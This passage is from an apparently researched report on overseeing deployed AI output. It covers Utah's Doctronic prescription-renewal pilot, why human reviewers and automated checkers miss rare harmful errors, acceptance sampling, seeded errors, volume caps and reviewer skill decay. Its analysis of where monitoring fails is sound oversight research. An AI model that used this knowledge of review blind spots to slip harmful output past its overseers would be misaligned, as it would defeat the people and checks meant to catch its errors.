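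To decide how much checking is worthwhile, Utah would need to know how often ordinary renewals go wrong and how many patients would otherwise go without their drugs. If 2% of the AI's renewals were inappropriate, the AI could still be an improvement on a rushed clinic where 4% were. Doctronic's published results compare the AI with doctors who were reviewing its work, not with the care patients would otherwise have received.

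### Where the pilots stood in December 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, so doctors were checking every renewal. The agreement's initial 12-month term ended in October 2026 and could be extended once by up to 12 months. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the pilot as still running, which suggests the state extended it.

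Utah has started an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party validate Doctronic's data, but it does not appear to have published results from either. The state's three-month update mentioned an outside test that found potential weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the AI. The office concluded that the existing safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

Utah has also extended the approach to other kinds of care. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One of them allows an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of doctor review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription is harder to check than a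 renewal because the patient has no record of tolerating the drug.

On 24 November, the AI office published draft legislation that would define "meaningful review" of medical AI. A licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output for the particular patient before it takes effect, and have the power to change or reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, a review wouldn't count if the clinician checked only a sample, checked outputs only afterwards, or had too little time to judge each case.

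By that definition, only the first 250 cases in the Legion and Doctronic agreements would receive meaningful review. The later phases could still go ahead, because the draft would allow AI to act without such review under a temporary agreement with the state. Companies would remain liable for malpractice. The legislature won't consider the draft until its 2027 session, and the office has said the wording may change.

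## Catching rare harmful failures

Utah's pass marks count every disagreement equally, so an AI can meet them even after recommending a dangerous renewal. Any buyer that sets its tolerance as an average error rate has the same problem, because a few harmful errors barely change the average.

A hypothetical company uses AI to produce 100,000 outputs a year. Of these, 1,000 contain ordinary errors, such as a wrong reference number, and 10 contain harmful ones, such as advice that could injure someone. A person reviews the 20,000 outputs with the lowest confidence scores before they are used and catches 70% of the errors in them. Afterwards, the company also audits a random 5% of the AI's original outputs.

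The score works well for ordinary errors and puts 800 of the 1,000 in the reviewed fifth, where the reviewer catches 560. But if harmful errors are no more likely than other outputs to get low scores, only about two of the ten reach the reviewer, and the other eight go into use unread. The reviewer also misses some of the harmful errors that do get reviewed, so an average of 8.6 get through.

About 0.45% of outputs are still wrong after review, so a company that tolerates errors in 0.5% of outputs would be within its limit. The error rate would still be below 0.5% if the AI made 50 harmful errors a year instead of 10.

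The chance that the audit contains at least one of the ten harmful errors is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the auditor also misses 30% of errors, the chance of finding one falls to about 30%. The company would have to audit about 26% of its outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one error in the sample.

Far fewer harmful errors get through if the confidence score ranks them as low as ordinary errors. Eight of the ten then reach the reviewer, who catches 5.6 on average, so 4.4 get through instead of 8.6 with no extra reading. However, most confidence scores predict whether an output is wrong, not how much damage it could do. To find out how its score ranks harmful errors, the company needs a collection of them, which takes a long time to build at ten a year.

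People notice large errors more easily. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after errors were planted in some of the ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. But a small error, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, can still do great harm.

### Why people miss rare errors

A detection rate of 70% may also be too optimistic for errors this rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

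A later study used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Of the 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The data covered about 200 million trials, so chance can't explain the gap. Players may have found the rarest items harder to spot partly because they had seldom seen them.

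In the game, how often each kind of item appeared mattered, as well as how often bags contained something banned. About 4% of the low-scoring outputs contain an ordinary error, so the company's reviewer sees plenty of errors, but harmful ones could still be rare enough to miss. If the reviewer catches only 27% of the harmful errors they see, 9.5 of the ten get through with the poor score and 7.8 with the good one.

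The usual explanation for the prevalence effect is that people change their *decision criterion*, the amount of evidence they need before they report a target. Under the standard model, a reviewer might at first catch 84% of errors and wrongly object to 16% of sound outputs. If the reviewer became more reluctant to object, those rates could fall to 50% and about 2%, even though the reviewer could still tell errors from sound outputs just as well.

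*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets didn't change significantly. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects. Most of the studies also used target rates of 2% to 5%, far above the company's harmful error rate of one in 10,000.

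Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than encouraging people to object.

### Whether the effect applies to checking AI output

The effect disappeared in one early experiment when people could correct themselves. For *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of other objects, and let half of them press a key to change their previous answer.

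| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered too quickly. When people could correct their answers, the rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, although ten people are too few to rule out a real increase. They also cite a 2003 study in which the rarity of disease did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while people in the tool experiment answered in under three seconds on average.

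Later evidence is less reassuring. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate it.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they were right, because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for them. But Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback, and those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of rare targets.

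No published experiment seems to have varied only how often AI output is wrong and then measured what share of the errors people catch. The 1,053 testers of coding-agent prompts caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but fatigue could explain that decline just as well as the rarity of dangerous commands could.

The nearest evidence comes from people who label images for training AI. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users of a labelling app look for cancerous blood cells, and also reanalysed an earlier experiment with students. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

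When each reviewer is more likely to miss a harmful error than to catch it, a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer would. If three reviewers each catch 40% of harmful errors independently, a majority of them will catch only 35%. A company that adds reviewers should instead investigate whenever any one of them objects, which would catch 78% in this example but also produce more false alarms.

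### Acceptance sampling

In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed *acceptance sampling*, in which a buyer inspects a random sample from a batch of manufactured goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The buyer chooses a tolerated defect rate and a *buyer's risk*, which is the chance of accepting a batch whose defect rate is at that limit. These two choices determine the sample size.

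In the simplest plan, the buyer accepts a batch only if a sample of n items contains no defects. The calculation is the same as for the rule of three, with the tolerated defect rate p as the limit and the buyer's risk β in place of 5%:

n = ln β / ln(1 − p)

For a large batch and a buyer's risk of 10%, the sample sizes are:

| Tolerated defect rate | Items to inspect |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
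| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 |

Under this plan, a seller's batch with a 0.5% defect rate, half the tolerated 1%, would still fail about 68% of the time. Many buyers therefore take a larger sample and allow a few defects. Utah's pass marks for prescription renewals have the same form.

Buyers also adjust inspection to a supplier's record. Under a common rule, a buyer switches to a stricter plan when two of five consecutive batches fail, and switches back after five in a row pass.

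Acceptance sampling could work well for the company's ordinary errors. The buyer has to state a tolerance and a risk, and 230 outputs are enough to test a limit of 1%. But a sample of that size has a 98% chance of containing none of the harmful errors. If the company tested one such sample a month for harmful errors alone, there would be about a 0.5% chance that two of five samples would fail and trigger stricter inspection.

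The method also depends on inspectors recognising defects and on the buyer being able to hold a batch until the results are known. A factory can leave a crate of bolts unused while it waits, but many AI outputs go into use one at a time, within seconds.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, goes further and argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because a judgement about one document doesn't generalise to others. That claim seems too strong, since a law firm can estimate how often its AI invents citations by checking a random sample of briefs. However, a low average rate doesn't justify filing a particular brief without reading it.

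### How much four changes would help

The table shows four changes to the company's original arrangement, in which harmful errors are no more likely than other outputs to get low scores. It assumes that high-stakes categories make up 5% of outputs, are spread evenly across the scores, and contain eight of the ten harmful errors. The automated check flags 80% of errors and 2% of sound outputs, and a person reviews the flagged outputs. Reviewers catch 70% of errors unless the table gives another figure.

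| Change | Harmful errors that get through | Extra outputs people read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.6 | 0 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of errors | 8.2 | 0 |
| People review everything in high-stakes categories | 4.1 | 4,000 |
| Software checks every unread output | 4.1 | about 1,800 |
| The company halves its output but reviews as many | 3.6 | 0 |

Better reviewers make little difference while eight of the ten harmful errors never reach them. If people review everything in the high-stakes categories, though, raising the share of errors they catch to 90% reduces the number of harmful errors that get through from 4.1 to 2.4.

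### Separate limits and mandatory review

A separate limit for each level of severity prevents a good average from hiding harmful errors. The company could tolerate ordinary errors in 0.5% of outputs but suspend the system after a single harmful one, as the colonoscopy chatbot trial does. Setting such a limit takes little effort, but an isolated mistake can interrupt a useful service.

The limit has no effect until somebody finds a harmful error. The company's audit has only a 30% chance of finding one in a year, so in most years the audit wouldn't trigger the limit.

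A limit on severe failures also works better as a count than as a percentage. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters where errors can do severe harm. If the company's AI becomes half as likely to make a harmful error but produces three times as much output, harmful errors rise from 10 a year to 15.

Severity can also affect what reviewers look for. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards in a search task reduced the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. A company could therefore pay reviewers more for catching a harmful error than a trivial one, though the experiment did not involve AI output.

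The company could also require review of all output in specified high-stakes categories, as US health rules do for translations of critical medical text. In the example, the rate of harmful errors is 0.16% in those categories, 16 times the 0.01% rate across all the company's output.

That is still rare. Players of the airport game found only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the company's reviewers did no better, 7.7 harmful errors would get through despite the extra 4,000 readings. Mandatory review also does not cover the two harmful errors outside the named categories, unless those outputs get low scores.

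### Seeded errors

Seeded errors could counter the prevalence effect by making errors seem more common. Many countries require something similar in airport security, where software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays known to contain a T, followed by feedback, raised the detection rate on the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two target letters, the detection rate rose from 68% to 75.6%. False alarms did not increase significantly in either experiment.

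The benefit didn't carry over to targets the researchers hadn't seeded. When every seeded display contained one of the two letters, people became no better at finding the other. A company that plants wrong doses may therefore make its reviewers better at finding them but no better at noticing a missing allergy warning. It also can't plant a kind of failure nobody there has thought of.

Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of displays with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people screen each image. Two readers are expensive, though, so using one reader and some known cases could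 still be worthwhile if it matched their performance.

Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous cells in the known images used to give labellers feedback. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Labellers missed about 35–40% of these cancerous cells when the share in the feedback images was also 20%. When it was half, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

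The researchers got a better result by asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. They used the known images to correct each person's tendency to guess too low, averaged nine people's answers, and corrected the average again. This reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Nine judgements per output would be too expensive for most buyers, but a company could use the method for a small high-stakes category.

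Seeding lets the company measure how well its reviewers detect harmful errors, even if it doesn't improve their detection. With 100 planted harmful errors, the company could estimate its reviewers' detection rate to within about nine percentage points. If reviewers checked only two natural harmful errors a year, collecting the same evidence would take 50 years. Seeding also makes it affordable to pay reviewers for careful work on a very accurate AI, an arrangement otherwise subject to the contracting paradox.

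### Automated second checks

Software can check all 80,000 outputs that the company's reviewer never sees, but it also raises false alarms. A check that wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs produces about 1,600 false alarms, or 250 for every harmful error it flags.

Two automated checks can miss the same errors, just as two people can. If each check misses 20% of errors and the misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If half of each check's misses are errors that neither can detect, about 11% get past both.

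In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. This is good evidence for combining different systems, although Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate as a buyer adds systems.

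All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI models that check clinical notes. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, but none made the models good enough at detecting omissions in individual notes. Adding more models of the same kind may therefore do little to catch a note that leaves out a dangerous allergy.

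An AI checker can be right about most of the mistakes it flags and still miss many others. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on research papers, and it caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate test on 60 papers, people confirmed 263 of its 316 flags, or 83%. A buyer who saw only the 83% figure might overestimate how many mistakes the checker catches.

An automated check can also make human reviewers less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

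Missing flags cause a similar problem. Research cited in *The message matters* found that when software failed to highlight a cancer, people missed it more often than they did without software. A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the software's, as radiologists did for higher-risk scans in the Swedish trial.

It can also keep reviewing some unflagged cases. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of benefit payments, when the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, only 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI flags alone, but 25 did with ordinary review of unflagged cases as well.

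### Limits on volume

A company can also produce less. Naito expresses the constraint as:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each one takes to review properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or rush.

Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if output keeps growing. If output grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years before the work exceeds their capacity.

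Naito proposes capping reviewers' hours, limiting how much each person can submit, and penalizing people who send long or complicated submissions. In simulations, this typically delayed overload three years longer than hiring alone did. The result depends on assumed figures, and hiring alone beat the proposal more often than it lost when the restrictions on complexity were weak and people quickly learned to evade them. Capping hours also creates a queue. By year ten of a typical simulation, reviewers still couldn't handle half of all submissions.

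The proposal is for institutions such as courts and patent offices, which can't control how much people send them. A company that runs its own AI can generate fewer outputs. In the example, halving production reduces the harmful errors that get through from 8.6 to 3.6, but it gives up 50,000 outputs, nearly all of them sound. Cutting production makes the most sense for outputs that nobody particularly needs.

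### Reversible actions and incident reports

Some errors do little harm if someone can undo them in time. A coding agent could move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, and a payment system could wait an hour before sending money to a new account. This approach adds delay and uses storage, and it can't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

Letting reviewers undo a decision can also help them catch rare failures. When Fleck and Mitroff let people change their last answer, the share of rare targets they missed fell from 27% to 10%. Some reviewers of AI output may also realise their mistake just after clicking "approve", but an undo button won't help those who never notice the problem.

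Incident reporting relies on users to report when an output has caused harm. Unlike review, it covers all 100,000 outputs. If eight harmful errors go into use unread and each has a 30% chance of leading to a report, the company has a 94% chance of hearing about at least one. Even if that chance is only 10% per error, the company has a 57% chance of hearing about at least one, compared with a 40% chance that the random audit includes at least one harmful error.

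Reports arrive after the harm, and somebody has to connect it to the AI. A customer who gets a wrong refund may complain the same day, but a patient who falls ill may never suspect that a prescription renewal was the cause. Errors of omission are especially hard to report, because people often don't know what they should have been told. The company also has to give staff time to investigate reports, including those that turn out to have nothing to do with the AI.

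### Keeping reviewers skilled

If software does most of the checking, people may lose the ability to do it themselves. Gan and Gan (2026) model this problem in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, assuming that people's skill declines without practice and that practice costs money. The better the automated checker, the less a skilled person adds while it is working, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs pays for less practice.

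In their illustration, one organisation has a weak checker and another a strong one:

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker does no routine practice. Once it starts retraining, the gap narrows to six percentage points within ten model periods, but errors get through in the meantime. Maintaining enough skill to catch at least half of errors during any failure would raise its costs by about 15%.

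It could also tell reviewers to object more readily. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, even if reviewers become no more skilled. Rare errors have the opposite effect, making reviewers less ready to object.

These figures come from a model, but there is some evidence that skills decline. One study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres introduced AI to help find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients could explain part of the fall.

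Some industries already require recent practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Licensed reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, or complete 40 hours of supervised work before they resume. A company could have reviewers check some outputs each month without software. Because recent practice alone doesn't prove that someone can find a rare error, the company could also plant errors and measure how many the reviewers catch.

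### Whether human review is the wrong tool

Many buyers depend heavily on people to catch failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. Several researchers doubt that people can catch failures by reading finished outputs.

*From Process to Evidence* argues that reviewing a legal draft can't reveal a missing precedent, even in principle, because nothing in the draft points to what is absent. A lawyer would have to redo the research to find it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues more broadly that output review alone can't reliably catch agents' costly or irreversible errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work.

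Reviewers may also not know when to look harder. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people overseeing a coding agent were about equally confident in every task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably. A company that asks reviewers to escalate whatever they feel unsure about will miss the failures that look fine to them.

A fixed rule is often better than a reviewer at catching failures that someone can describe in advance. Software can block any dose above a set maximum, any payment over a certain amount or any command that deletes a live database. The rule applies to all 100,000 outputs, without the lapses caused by a reviewer's fatigue. Like the mandatory stop that could have prevented the overdose at UCSF, it needs a quick way for a qualified person to approve exceptions.

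People can find some omissions by reading. In the study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A doctor who knows the signs of a blood clot can notice that a reply fails to mention them. People bring knowledge that is in neither the output nor the software's rules, so they are most useful for catching failures that nobody has described.

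A buyer also can't seed those failures, put them in a mandatory category or block them with a rule. Unless the score happens to send them to a reviewer, the buyer will probably learn of them only from a random audit or a report of harm, after somebody has used the output.
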